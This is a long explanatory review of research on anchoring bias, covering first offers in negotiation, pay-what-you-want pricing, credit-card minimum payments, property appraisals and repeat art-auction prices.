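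The estimate for failed deals is less precise because only seven studies measured them. If 80 per cent of negotiations would succeed after a moderate offer, a g of −0.42 implies that about 65 per cent would succeed after an ambitious one. People who received ambitious offers were also less satisfied, for example with the outcome or how the other side treated them. This could be costly for a seller who hopes to deal with the same buyer again.

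### Does it really pay to go first?

Petrowsky and colleagues checked for publication bias with seven methods. They found little sign of it in the results on failed deals and satisfaction, but 14 of the 21 checks on the other three results suggested bias.

The advantage of going first held up least well after correction for publication bias. Four methods gave corrected estimates of −0.13, −0.03, 0.10 and 0.32, and only the last differed significantly from zero. For ambitious offers, the corrected estimates were 0.32 and 0.56, while a selection model showed no bias. The link between the size of the first offer and the final terms was also weaker under some methods but remained large.

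Some of the larger studies support the lower estimates of the advantage of going first. In 2008, Michael Cotter and James Henley reported results from ten rounds of negotiation, with over 300 participants in the analysis of each round. First movers did slightly better in the first round and slightly worse in the other nine. Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, which found much larger advantages, had 32 to 40 negotiations each.

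Petrowsky and colleagues still generally advise people to make the first offer. Another of their checks, based on the pattern of significant results, suggested that some of the advantages are real. But the evidence fits better with first offers helping in some negotiations and hurting in others than with a general rule.

Going first is risky for people who don't know how much the other side values the item. Someone who asks £500 for a guitar may be talking to a buyer who was about to offer £700. Maaravi and Levy (2017), in *When your anchor sinks your boat*, studied negotiations in which one side had perfect background information and the other had none. Each side did better when the other made the first offer. An informed negotiator who goes first risks giving away what they know.

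### How failed deals distort the average

Researchers who compare final prices have often left out failed negotiations, which have no final price. This can make an ambitious first offer look profitable when it isn't.

Suppose that 100 people are each selling a boat that is worth £10,000 to them, each to a different buyer. Fifty of the buyers would settle at £12,000 and the other fifty at £14,000. If the sellers open with a moderate offer, everyone reaches a deal. If they open with an ambitious one, 20 of the £12,000 buyers walk away, and the remaining buyers pay the same prices as they would have after a moderate offer.

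| | Moderate offer | Ambitious offer |
|---|---|---|
| Deals at £12,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Deals at £14,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Average price, deals only | £13,000 | £13,250 |
| Average gain per seller, including failures | £3,000 | £2,600 |

The average price rises by £250 only because buyers who would have paid less are lost, and no buyer pays more. When failed negotiations are counted as a gain of zero, the ambitious sellers are £400 worse off on average.

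Real experiments can lose many participants this way. A 2012 experiment by Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues compared first offers of £280 and £140. The meta-analysis gives an effect of 5.38 on the final price, based on a sample of 35, while the analysis of failed negotiations in the same experiment had a sample of 160.

Failures and delays matter even more to people who negotiate repeatedly. In *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), Yossi Maaravi and colleagues studied the tactic of opening with an extreme offer. According to *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* (2021), first movers in the 2014 market experiment made less profit overall because their negotiations took longer and failed more often. Their counterparts were also less willing to negotiate with them again.

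### Two larger experiments

Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 Americans, all of whom played buyers responding to a seller's first offer. The experiments could therefore test the effect of an ambitious offer but not of going first.

In the first experiment, 1,052 people negotiated to buy a pharmaceutical factory and were told to pay no more than $25 million. The seller asked for $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the second, 1,069 people negotiated over several issues in the sale of a café and were told to score a minimum number of points. Participants in both experiments estimated the chance that the talks would fail, rated the relationship with the seller, and then made as many as four counteroffers.

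Each step up in the seller's first offer raised the buyers' final counteroffers by about 0.50 standard deviations for the factory and 0.38 for the café. Higher first offers also made buyers expect failure more often and view the relationship less favorably.

The seller followed a script and rejected every counteroffer below the original demand, so these were not full negotiations. In three of the four factory groups, buyers could not reach a deal without exceeding their limit. The final counteroffers show how far buyers moved under pressure, but not what price two people would have agreed on.

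After the last counteroffer, the researchers asked about eight possible explanations:

- adjusting too little from the first offer
- thinking about the good points of what was for sale
- seeing the seller as powerful
- believing that the seller could have asked for more
- finding the seller unpleasant
- feeling angry
- thinking about one's own financial limits
- learning which issues mattered most to the seller (in the café sale)

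Anger best predicted how likely buyers thought a deal was and how they rated the relationship. The seller's apparent power helped explain the counteroffers, especially for the factory.

In their summary, Petrowsky and colleagues say that selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it, drove the effect of first offers on counteroffers. But buyers who saw higher first offers reported thinking less about the good points of the factory or café, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The results of an earlier preregistered experiment on general anchoring also fit this theory less well than the theory of insufficient adjustment. Yet buyers who saw higher offers also reported less insufficient adjustment, so their answers did not support that theory either.

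These answers are weak evidence against both theories, because people may not notice what draws them towards a number. The buyers also answered the questions after making their counteroffers, so they may have been justifying what they had already done.

### Why do extra issues weaken the effect?

In the meta-analysis, the average effect on the terms of a deal was 1.17 in negotiations about one issue, 0.35 with two issues and 0.71 with three or more. The figure for two issues comes from only five studies, so the rise from two issues to three or more may be due to chance.

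The effect is weaker partly because a good opening offer is harder to choose when it has to cover several issues, and partly because the offer can reveal what the first mover cares about. The Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* describes research by David Loschelder and colleagues, who added a transfer date to the factory sale. If both sides want the same date and the seller proposes it first, the buyer can pretend to prefer a different one, then "give in" in return for a lower price.

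In another experiment by Loschelder and colleagues, first movers had an advantage of 0.66 when their offers did not reveal their priorities. They had a disadvantage of 1.58 when their offers did reveal their priorities and the negotiators were self-interested. The samples were small (40 and 25 results), but the difference is large.

The factory and café experiments fit this pattern, since the first offer had a stronger effect on counteroffers for the factory than for the café. But the two sales differed in more than the number of issues. For example, one used dollars and the other used points, so we can't conclude from this comparison that complexity alone weakened the effect.

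### How much of this is anchoring bias?

A first offer can influence the price even if it changes nobody's judgement. As *Precious Property or Magnificent Money* explains, negotiators trade concessions and eventually meet somewhere between the first offer and the counteroffer. In the simplest case:

final price = (first offer + counteroffer) ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer has decided to offer $16 million for a factory whatever the seller says. They settle at $21 million if the seller opens at $26 million, and at $26 million if the seller opens at $36 million. The higher first offer raises the price by $5 million without changing the buyer's opinion of the factory.

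Counteroffers are a better test of anchoring than final prices. A buyer who expects to split the difference should answer a higher demand with a lower counteroffer. Buyers in the two preregistered experiments instead offered more when the demand was higher, so something about the first offer must have raised their counteroffers.

That pull may be partly reasonable, just as a judge has some reason to move towards a prosecutor's demand. *First offers*, a review of the subject, points out that a first offer is often the first real information a negotiator gets about which prices the other side might accept. Nobody has worked out how far a sensible person should move in either case.

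Politeness may also affect counteroffers. Ames and Mason (2015), in *Tandem Anchoring*, studied offers that give a range, such as $7,000 to $7,500. They found evidence that people take both ends as signals of the reservation price, and that a range makes an extreme counteroffer seem less polite. Someone may therefore raise a counteroffer to avoid being rude, without misjudging what the item is worth.

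If first offers work partly as information, they should matter less to people who are already informed. Orr and Guthrie found a correlation of 0.54 when the recipient knew little about the other side's position and 0.38 when the recipient knew something about it. The difference is in the expected direction, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The remaining correlation could reflect bias, negotiators splitting the difference, or both.

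The wording of a proposal can matter as much as the number. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (2019) compared offers, which emphasised what the first mover would give, with requests, which emphasised what the first mover wanted in return. In one experiment, going first was an advantage of 1.33 with an offer and a disadvantage of 1.31 with a request. A simple pull towards the first number would not explain this reversal.

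An experiment by Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie, which Orr and Guthrie describe, suggests that a first offer can influence people even when they don't need the information it provides. Students considered a final settlement offer of $12,000 in a dispute over a defective car. They were more likely to accept it if the seller had opened at $2,000 than at $10,000. They already knew the final offer, so they did not need the first one as a clue to what the seller would pay. The low opening had probably reduced their expectations, although some students may have wanted to reward a large concession.

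### Evidence from outside the classroom

Of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues, 366 come from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises. People in these studies usually deal with a stranger once and have little to lose if the talks fail, which may make them bolder or less careful than professionals.

In a 2013 study of business-to-business price negotiations with a sample of 284, Dirk Moosmayer and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.91 between first offers and final prices. This is one of the largest correlations, well above the average of 0.62. But companies often base their opening prices on costs and previous deals, which also influence the final price, so the higher correlation does not mean that anchoring is stronger in business. The asking prices of houses raise the same problem.

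Experiments with professionals can isolate the effect of a number by giving everyone the same case. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked people in the insurance industry for the most they would pay to settle a claim after a road accident. Some read that the driver's policy covered up to $150,000, and others that it covered up to $500,000. Nobody wanted to pay the full limit, but the average maximum was $51,111 with the lower limit and $79,352 with the higher one.

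The medians were much closer, at $50,000 and $60,000, which gives an anchoring index of only about 0.03, compared with 0.36 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. A first offer, such as a real demand from the injured person, might have influenced the professionals more than the policy limit, which they knew was only a ceiling. In another experiment with insurers, Rachlinski and Guthrie found that an anchor had no significant effect on the settlements the insurers proposed.

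## Does anchoring affect what consumers actually pay?

Anchors can change what people pay with their own money, but less reliably than they change what people say they would pay. The best evidence comes from sales in which customers choose their own price and from minimum payments on credit-card bills. Researchers have tested both settings with real and hypothetical payments, and usually found a smaller effect, or none, when the money was real.

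### A doughnut for 25 cents, or whatever you want

*Anchoring in payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) reports 16 field studies with 21,997 participants and four studies of hypothetical scenarios with 3,174. Nearly all the field studies were pay-what-you-want sales, in which the seller can suggest a price but customers decide what to pay. Customers are often unsure how much is appropriate, which should make them easy to influence.

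Anchoring can be strong even when people spend real money. In one study, researchers sold glazed doughnuts at the University of California, Berkeley, for 27 days. The price was "$0.25 or Pay What You Want", "$1.75 or Pay What You Want", or pay what you want with no amount suggested. Customers paid an average of $0.44 with the low anchor, $0.66 with no anchor and $1.04 with the high one. The difference in payments between the low and high anchors gives a d of 1.08 and an anchoring index of 0.40 (using means), slightly higher than the index in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

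A sign with a low price might attract people who like to pay little. To check this, the researchers sometimes put only the stall's name on the sign and let customers draw one of the three offers from a box after deciding to buy. The anchors affected these customers about as much as the others, so the type of customer does not explain the result.

The signs affected how many people bought a doughnut. With the 25-cent sign, 382 of 14,631 passers-by bought one, compared with 87 of 14,548 with the $1.75 sign. At the average payments above, the stall took roughly $11.50 per 1,000 passers-by with the low anchor and $6.20 with the high one. The high anchor more than doubled the average payment per doughnut, but takings nearly halved because fewer people bought one.

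In another study, museum staff told arriving visitors they could pay a certain amount "or pay what you want". Visitors paid an average of $2.47 each when the amount was one cent, $3.24 when staff suggested no amount and $3.47 when they suggested $5. Only the low anchor changed payments significantly compared with no suggestion.

Jung and colleagues conclude that low anchors influence payments more than high ones, because a low anchor makes paying little seem acceptable. The museum study is only modest evidence for this, because with about 100 groups of visitors per condition it could easily have missed a 50-cent increase. In the doughnut sale, the high anchor moved the average payment by more cents than the low one did. If the explanation is right, though, some of the effect is not a mistake, since a visitor who pays less after hearing that one cent is acceptable may have learned something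 about what the museum expects.

### Why $50 worked no better than $20

Several of the studies took place on the website of a retailer that sells bundles of digital goods such as e-books. Customers chose a price with a slider, and the researchers randomly varied the default price at which it started. In one sale with 3,978 customers, the minimum price was $3, and anyone who paid at least $10 received extra items.

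| Default price | Average payment |
|---|---|
| $8 | $8.88 |
| $20 | $9.89 |
| $50 | $9.88 |

Raising the default from $8 to $20 added about a dollar to the average payment. Raising it by another $30 added nothing.

Jung and colleagues explain this by the percentile gap between the anchors, or how far apart they fall in the distribution of payments. Yoon and colleagues later measured the same gap for stated prices. In this sale, $20 was at the 99th percentile and $50 at the 100th, so the anchors differed by $30 but only about one percentile point. In a smaller sale with 303 customers, the defaults were $3, $9 and $20. Payments rose significantly between the $3 and $9 defaults, which were $6 and about 70 percentile points apart, but not between $9 and $20, which were $11 but only 27 points apart.

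Across the field studies of payments, pairs of anchors less than 50 percentile points apart never produced a significant effect, while six of the seven pairs more than 50 points apart did. The gap in dollars predicted the effect much less well. Insufficient adjustment would explain why, because someone willing to pay between $5 and $12 will find both $20 and $50 too high and may adjust down only to $12 from either.

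The anchors may have influenced the payments used to calculate the percentiles, a problem that also affects the research on stated willingness to pay. But strong anchoring could not have created most of the small gaps here, since hardly anyone pays $20 for such a bundle, whatever the default is.

A low default may have worked by drawing attention away from the bonus price. In both sales just described, the lowest default was below the bonus price and the other two were above it. When the retailer used only defaults above the bonus price, they had no reliable effect. But a hypothetical version of the smaller sale, with 581 participants, counts against this explanation, because the effect of the $3 and $9 defaults was much the same whether or not participants saw a bonus price.

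Anchoring can look strong in laboratories and weak in shops partly because researchers often set their anchors far apart in percentile terms, whereas a business is more likely to choose between two plausible prices. When the retailer tried defaults of $12 and $15, which were only 10 percentile points apart, 3,214 customers paid averages of $8.80 and $8.88 respectively.

Jung and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of anchors that were closer together. On the retailer's website, they told some customers that the previous customer had paid $8 and others that the previous customer had paid $12. The first group paid $11.10 on average and the second paid $11.17. At a children's museum, suggested donations of $0.50, $1 and $2 made no significant difference to what 957 groups of visitors gave. Precise anchors such as $19.99 did not consistently work better than round ones.

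### The same choices with imaginary money

To find out whether their methods were at fault, the researchers repeated some of the sales as hypothetical questions for online participants. Two designs that had failed with real payments now produced significant effects:

| Anchors | Average real payments | Average hypothetical payments |
|---|---|---|
| $1 and $3 for a doughnut | $0.91 and $0.84 | $0.82 and $1.49 |
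| $14 and $28.88 for a bundle | $10.68 and $11.26 | $13.01 and $15.78 |

Small samples might explain the failure with real doughnuts, but not the one with bundles. That comparison included more than 1,500 customers, and the 58-cent difference corresponds to a d of only about 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.20, below the d of 0.28 in the hypothetical version.

Jung and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of payments when they don't have to pay, so a very high anchor can seem reasonable. In another hypothetical doughnut sale, an anchor of $50 produced an average payment of $1.52, compared with $1.09 for an anchor of $1.75. However, the people who answered online had not gone looking for a doughnut or a bundle of e-books, so they differed from the real customers in more than whether they had to pay.

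One field study suggests that the cost to the customer matters more than the setting. Customers of the online retailer could choose how to split their payment between the e-books' writers and the retailer, without changing the total they paid. On average, they gave the writers 62 per cent when the default was around 50 per cent, and 89 per cent when it was around 90 per cent (d = 2.35).

Most customers left the default unchanged, perhaps because they did not care. Among the third of customers who changed it, the averages were still 74 and 86 per cent (d = 0.85). Anchoring can therefore be strong in a real shop when the choice costs the customer nothing. The first doughnut sale shows that it can also occur when the choice costs something, contrary to the claim that price anchors work only in hypothetical decisions.

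### The smallest number on a credit-card bill

Credit-card companies let people pay any amount between a required minimum and the full balance. In Britain, the usual formula is:

minimum payment = the larger of £5 and (1% of the balance + interest + fees)

Paying only the minimum on a credit card is expensive. In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2023) give the example of a £1,000 debt at 18.9 per cent interest. Someone who makes no new purchases and pays only the minimum, which starts at around £25 and falls with the debt, takes 18 and a half years to clear it. Someone who keeps paying £25 a month takes about five years and saves over £750 in interest.

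If the minimum payment on a credit-card bill acts as an anchor, printing it could lead people to pay less than they otherwise would. Stewart (2009), in *The Cost of Anchoring on Credit-Card Minimum Repayments*, tested this by giving 413 people a mock bill for £435.76 and asking what they could afford to repay. About half of the bills showed a minimum payment of £5.42, and the rest showed no minimum.

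About 55 per cent of people said they would pay in full, whether or not the bill showed a minimum payment. The others offered an average of £99 when it did and £175 when it did not. Across all participants, removing the minimum raised the average payment by about 8 per cent of the bill. Other researchers have since found similar effects in many online experiments.

### What happens when a real minimum changes?

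Anchoring is harder to show in real payments, because people who are short of cash also pay the minimum. In *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards* (a 2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2019), Keys and Wang studied records from companies with about a quarter of the American market for general-purpose cards. They found that 29 per cent of accounts usually paid at or near the minimum, with 9 per cent paying exactly the minimum in most months and 20 per cent paying up to $50 more.

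Income was only weakly related to these small payments. People earning over $150,000 paid less than a tenth of their balance 38 per cent of the time. But income is a poor measure of spare cash, so Keys and Wang looked at what happened when card companies changed their formulas for the minimum payment.

Suppose a credit card's minimum payment rises from $20 to $40. A cardholder who was paying $30 because they could spare no more must find another $10 or miss the payment, while one who was paying $50 can carry on as before. If shortage of cash is the only reason for small payments, the share of people paying $40 or less should stay the same. But if some people choose their payment by adding $10 to the minimum, they will go from paying $30 to $50, and that share will fall.

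Keys and Wang found such a reduction after four increases in the minimum. About 18 per cent of the affected accounts had been paying no more than the new minimum, and this share fell by about 4 percentage points. The fall is equivalent to 22 per cent of the accounts in that group. Keys and Wang then assumed that the same proportion applied to all accounts paying no more than $50 above the minimum, which were 42 per cent of the total:

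share of all accounts that anchor = 0.22 × 0.42 ≈ 9%

(The working paper's text gives the 18 and 42 per cent the other way round, but its results follow only from this arrangement.)

One credit card company reduced its minimum payment by an average of about $30 for the accounts affected. The holders of 12 to 15 per cent of these accounts then went from paying more than the old minimum to paying that amount or less. They had no new financial reason to pay less, since they could have paid the old minimum all along. From this change, Keys and Wang estimated that the holders of 20 per cent of all accounts anchor on the minimum payment.

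They call 9 and 20 per cent lower bounds because the data cannot distinguish someone who always pays exactly the minimum because of anchoring from someone who cannot afford to pay more. But the estimates also depend on the assumption that anchoring is equally common among all accounts paying within $50 of the minimum. The data show more directly that some people's payments follow the minimum in a way that a shortage of cash cannot explain.

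Another number on the bill, the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years, had far less influence. American law has required many credit card statements to show this amount since 2010, but Keys and Wang found that cardholders adopted it on fewer than 1 per cent of accounts. Many people pay online without opening their statements, so they may never have seen it.

### When a British lender hid the minimum

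Guttman-Kenney and colleagues first repeated Stewart's experiment with 7,938 responses from British cardholders. Participants imagined receiving a bill for about £533 or £3,217 and said how much they would pay. Hiding the minimum increased hypothetical payments by about 12 percentage points of the balance. The increase was 17 points among people whose real cards automatically paid the minimum, so hiding the minimum seemed likely to help the people with the costliest payment habit most.

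*Weighing Anchor on Credit Card Debt* (2023), which also reports on this survey, found that most of the increase came from people in less financial distress, and that hypothetical answers were closely related to real payments. There was therefore good reason to expect that hiding the minimum would reduce debt.

The researchers worked with a lender to test the change on the screen where new customers set up automatic payments, because no British lender would test it on the screen where customers make individual payments. Customers in the control group could choose to pay the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance each month. The treatment group's screen did not show the minimum-payment option, but customers could still get it by phoning the lender.

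The experiment covered 40,708 new cards. The treatment reduced the share of customers who set up automatic minimum payments from 36.9 to 9.6 per cent, and most of the others chose a fixed amount instead. A second lender withdrew after a week because it saw similarly large changes.

After seven monthly statements, customers in the treatment group were about 7 percentage points less likely to pay exactly the minimum, a fall of 23 per cent. Yet their debt was not significantly lower. The researchers would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5 per cent based on the change in automatic payments alone. Pooling all the months let them rule out a reduction of more than about 1.1 percentage points of the balance.

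Customers' other choices offset the change:

- Many chose fixed amounts that were barely above the minimum. As they used their new cards, their balances grew and the minimum rose too. By the seventh statement, the minimum had caught up with about a third of the fixed amounts.
- About 5 percentage points fewer customers set up any automatic payment, which led to slightly more missed payments.
- Customers with automatic payments made smaller payments by hand. By the seventh statement, those in the treatment group had paid £62 more automatically and £57 less by hand than those in the control group. This comparison is only suggestive, because the treatment also affected who had automatic payments.

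Some customers probably couldn't have paid much more. Of the 3,753 whose bank balances the researchers could see, about half had been overdrawn at some point in the previous 90 days. Only about 10 per cent were overdrawn on any one day, so a single bank balance can make people look much better able to repay their debts than they are. According to the published version's abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economics experiments, the best explanation for the results is that customers were often short of cash.

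The survey and the field experiment do not directly contradict each other, because they hid different things. The survey concerned a single manual payment, while the field experiment concerned an arrangement for future months. Someone paying a bill today knows roughly what they can spare, but setting up an automatic payment means allowing for a bad month, which is a sensible reason to choose a low amount.

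### Hiding the minimum on the payment screen itself

*Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) has since reported the missing test, an experiment with 6,714 cardholders who used an American lender's app. The control group could choose to pay the minimum, half of the statement balance, the full statement balance, the current balance or an amount of their own. One treatment group did not see the minimum, and another saw neither the minimum nor the half-balance option.

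Neither treatment detectably increased payments. Over the whole experiment, cardholders in the control group paid an average of 34.7 per cent of their balance. The average was 0.7 percentage points lower when the minimum was hidden and 0.3 points higher when both options were hidden. The margin of error was about 1.6 points, so the experiment rules out anything like the 12-point increase in the British survey.

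The treatments did make people less likely to pay exactly the minimum. After three statements, 16 per cent of the control group paid exactly that amount, compared with about 12 per cent of each treatment group. But some people just rounded up instead, and payments of up to a dollar above the minimum became about 50 per cent more common.

The 50 per cent option was in effect a high anchor, since it was well above what most people paid. Adding it made cardholders more likely to pay exactly half and, for the first few months, less likely to pay in full. As in the pay-what-you-want sales, the high anchor did not raise the average payment.

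The app also recorded the amounts people selected before they settled on a payment. People who could not see the minimum started lower, although they should have started higher if the minimum normally drags payments down. In the control group, the first choice was below the minimum 34 per cent of the time. This rose by 19 percentage points when the app hid the minimum and by 31 points when it hid both options. The app then showed the minimum in a warning to anyone who had chosen less, and most of them raised their payment to that amount or slightly more.

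This warning weakens the experiment as a test of anchoring, because many people in the treatment groups saw the number that the app was supposed to hide. Some may have entered a tiny amount to find out the minimum, although Guttman-Kenney found similar results after excluding people who entered zero or nothing. Cardholders could also have remembered the minimum from earlier bills. The British survey used the same kind of warning, but its participants saw an invented bill, so they had no earlier minimum to remember.

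### Is the minimum an anchor or a target?

Guttman-Kenney concludes that the minimum is a target, an amount that people make an effort to reach, rather than an anchor. Aiming for it makes sense because missing it has consequences, such as a late fee. People with a target should often land on it or just above it and rarely just below, whereas an anchor attracts judgements from both sides.

To test whether the minimum payment acts as an anchor or a target, Guttman-Kenney used a method that Bartels and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method is to calculate what share of the 1 per cent of payments closest to the minimum are at or above it, then repeat the calculation for the closest 2 per cent, 3 per cent and so on. If the minimum is an anchor, about half of the payments very close to it should be at or above it, whereas if it is a target, nearly all of them should be. The estimate was 98.5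 per cent.

This is good evidence that people aim to pay at least the minimum, but it does not rule out other effects of the minimum. The late fee would keep people from paying slightly less than the minimum even if the minimum also anchored them. Someone who could afford $60 might pay $15 because the app shows a minimum of $11, and the test would count that payment as consistent with a target. Payments did not rise when the app hid the minimum, which is stronger evidence against anchoring.

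Guttman-Kenney also reinterprets Keys and Wang's results. People who aim to pay a little more than the minimum will change their payments when the minimum changes, even if the minimum has not distorted their judgement of what they can afford. This could explain why some cardholders paid less after their minimum fell. Even under this explanation, a figure chosen by the card company influenced how much they paid, and some of them could have paid more.

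The American experiment is also a poor guide to what better-off cardholders would do. Its participants had low credit scores and an average credit limit of about $290. Only 4 per cent kept more than $1,000 in the bank throughout the 90 days before the experiment. Among that 4 per cent, hiding both options raised payments by an estimated 5.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 15. That range includes both no effect and the 12 points from the British survey.

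People with little cash cannot pay much more whatever the screen shows, so they provide a weak test of whether the minimum holds payments down. People who pay just above the minimum provide a better test, because they regularly pay more than they have to. Guttman-Kenney looked separately at the 18 per cent of participants who usually paid up to $50 above the minimum, the group in which Keys and Wang had found the most anchoring. Hiding both options lowered this group's payments by 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

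## Are valuers, forecasters and doctors anchored at work?

Estate agents value a house more highly when its listing price is higher, and experiments show that the listing price itself causes part of the difference. Records from art auctions, economic forecasting and emergency departments show similar patterns, but each has a plausible explanation besides anchoring.

The first figure a professional sees is usually informative, as a prosecutor's demand is, so a close link between that figure and a later judgement is not by itself evidence of bias. A painting that sold for a lot last time is probably a good painting, and last month's retail sales are a sensible starting point for predicting this month's.

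One way to separate bias from the good use of information is to compare cases that have different anchors but are alike in everything that should matter. Experimenters can create such cases by changing a number at random. Researchers who use existing records have to find an event that changed the anchor but not the thing people were judging, such as a boom that raised the price of every painting. Another way is to check the judgements against what happened later.

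### A house in Tucson

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale reported the experiment in which estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet. Scott Plous gives more detail in a textbook chapter, *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of agents each visited one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona, and had 20 minutes to look round. Their booklets covered other houses for sale nearby and recent sales. For each house, the booklets differed only in the listing price, which was about 4 or 11 per cent above or below an independent appraisal.

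The table gives the agents' average answers for the more expensive house, which the independent appraiser had valued at $135,000.

| Question | Listed at $119,900 | Listed at $129,900 | Listed at $139,900 | Listed at $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Recommended selling price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable price to pay | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
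| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

The average appraisal was $14,550 higher with the highest listing price than with the lowest, which gives an anchoring index of 0.49 (using means). The index for the other three questions is between 0.42 and 0.53. Students also gave higher valuations when the listing price was higher.

Most of the difference comes from the group shown the lowest listing price. Raising that price from $119,900 to $129,900 added about $12,600 to the average appraisal, but the next $20,000 added only about $2,000. The agents may have been surer of the highest price such a house could sell for than of the lowest, or a low listing price may have made them suspect something was wrong with the house. The unevenness could also be due to chance, since the agents were divided among two houses and four prices, which left fewer in each group.

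Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for the three considerations that had mattered most to them, and only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. Plous thinks many agents did not realise that it had influenced them, though he adds that some may have been reluctant to admit it. The listing price could also have had some effect on agents who did not rank it among their top three considerations.

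The agents had no reason to think the listing price was false, and sellers normally choose a price with professional advice, so it deserved some weight. An index of about 0.5 would be reasonable for an agent who thought the listing price was as reliable as all the other evidence combined. That seems like too much weight for people who had just walked through the house and could look up what neighbouring houses had sold for. But the results do not show how much weight the price deserved, so we cannot tell how much of the effect was a mistake.

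A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an even higher index of 0.67 among estate agents. Węgrzyn and Kuta (2024), in *The effect of anchoring bias on the estimation of asking and transaction prices*, used random numbers as anchors because, unlike list prices, they carry no information about a property's value. Participants' estimates of housing prices in Poland still differed with the number, by up to 10.5 per cent of the developer's asking price. That is the largest difference their statistical model implies, so the typical effect was smaller.

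### When the valuer already knows the price

American mortgage lenders rely on appraisers to check that a house is worth what the buyer has agreed to pay. The appraiser usually knows the agreed price. According to the mortgage company Fannie Mae, more than 90 per cent of appraisals are at or above that price.

*Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (2016), by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, examined homes that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, when only one of them knew the contract price. The appraisers who knew the price valued the homes 4.2 to 8.3 per cent higher on average. The research covered 8,533 homes, according to Real Estate Decoded's *Your Lender's Appraisal is Likely 4% Too High*. About 45 per cent of valuations by appraisers who did not know the contract price were at or above it, compared with 93 per cent of those by appraisers who did.

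Anchoring alone would not produce this pattern. Suppose a house has a contract price of $200,000 and an appraiser who didn't know this would value it at $190,000. With an anchoring index of 0.5, knowing the price would raise the valuation to $195,000, which is still too low to support the sale. An appraiser who would have said $210,000 would come down to $205,000. Partial anchoring moves valuations closer to the contract price but leaves the low ones below it and the high ones above it, so the share at or above the price would stay at about 45 per cent.

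To reach 93 per cent, many appraisers must have raised their valuations all the way to the contract price. They have reason to, because a low appraisal can force the buyer and seller to renegotiate or end the sale, and appraisers depend on lenders for repeat business. The contract price therefore looks more like a target than an anchor, as the minimum payment does for many credit-card holders.

Other research supports this explanation. *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Appraisal Bias* (2018) found that appraisers were more likely to inflate valuations when they often worked with the loan officer or estate agent involved. They inflated them mainly by giving some comparable sales more weight than others. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examined cases where one appraiser had described the same comparable house more than once. Some appraisers seemed to understate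 that house's features when they needed to justify a high contract price for the house they were valuing, which looks deliberate.

Knowing the agreed sale price clearly changes appraisals. Some of the change may be anchoring, and some may be reasonable, because the price a buyer has agreed to pay is evidence of what a house is worth. But appraisers who used the price only as evidence would sometimes lower their valuations, and the records show a strong tendency to raise them.

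### A painting that last sold in a boom

Art auctions are a good place to look for anchoring because each painting is unique and buyers can usually find out its last sale price. The economists Alan Beggs and Kathryn Graddy imagined two similar paintings by Matisse, one last sold in a strong market and the other in a weak one. If buyers judge the paintings only on their merits, both should now sell for the same price.

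In research published in 2009, Beggs and Graddy used sales of Impressionist and modern art in London and New York from 1980 to 1990, and of contemporary art at Christie's in London from 1982 to 1994. They first built a statistical model that predicts a painting's price from features such as the artist, size, date and materials, and from the state of the market in each half-year. Then they took paintings that had come up for sale twice and estimated this equation:

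price now = a × predicted price now + b × (previous price − predicted price now) + c × (previous price − predicted price then)

All the prices are in logarithms, which turns the gaps into proportional differences. (The full equation also includes a constant and the number of months between the sales.)

The last term accounts for quality that the model does not otherwise measure. If a painting sold for twice its predicted price last time, it may be unusually beautiful, and buyers should pay extra for it again. The middle term measures anchoring by comparing the previous price with what the painting should fetch in today's market.

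Suppose the model predicts that two paintings will sell for £100,000 each today. Both sold for exactly their predicted price last time, but one sold in a boom for £120,000 and the other in a slump for £80,000. Neither has shown any hidden quality, so the last term is zero for both. If b is 0, they should sell for the same amount, but if b is 0.71, the one last sold in the boom should sell for about a third more.

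The table gives the estimates of b, with the number of paintings in brackets.

| Paintings | Impressionist and modern | Contemporary |
|---|---|---|
| All that sold again | 0.71 (76) | 0.12 (34) |
| Sold again within three and a half years | 0.85 (54) | 0.50 (22) |
| Including those that failed to sell again | 0.63 (94) | 0.18 (47) |

Beggs and Graddy found that previous prices had a very large effect on the prices of Impressionist and modern art. If a painting's previous price was 10 per cent above its predicted price today, the new price would be about 6 to 9 per cent above the prediction. (The article's text gives this as 6.2 to 8.5 per cent "of this difference", but the coefficients imply 62 to 85 per cent.) For contemporary art, the effect was significant only among paintings that sold again quickly, apart from a borderline result when they included unsold works.

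The estimates that the auction houses publish before a sale also followed previous prices. This does not prove that their experts were anchored, because an expert who knows that buyers look at the last price should take it into account when predicting what buyers will pay.

If sellers had caused the effect by refusing to accept less than they had paid, paintings with a high previous price should have gone unsold more often. Beggs and Graddy found no sign of this and concluded that the buyers were anchoring, although 141 paintings are too few to rule out a modest effect on the chance of a sale.

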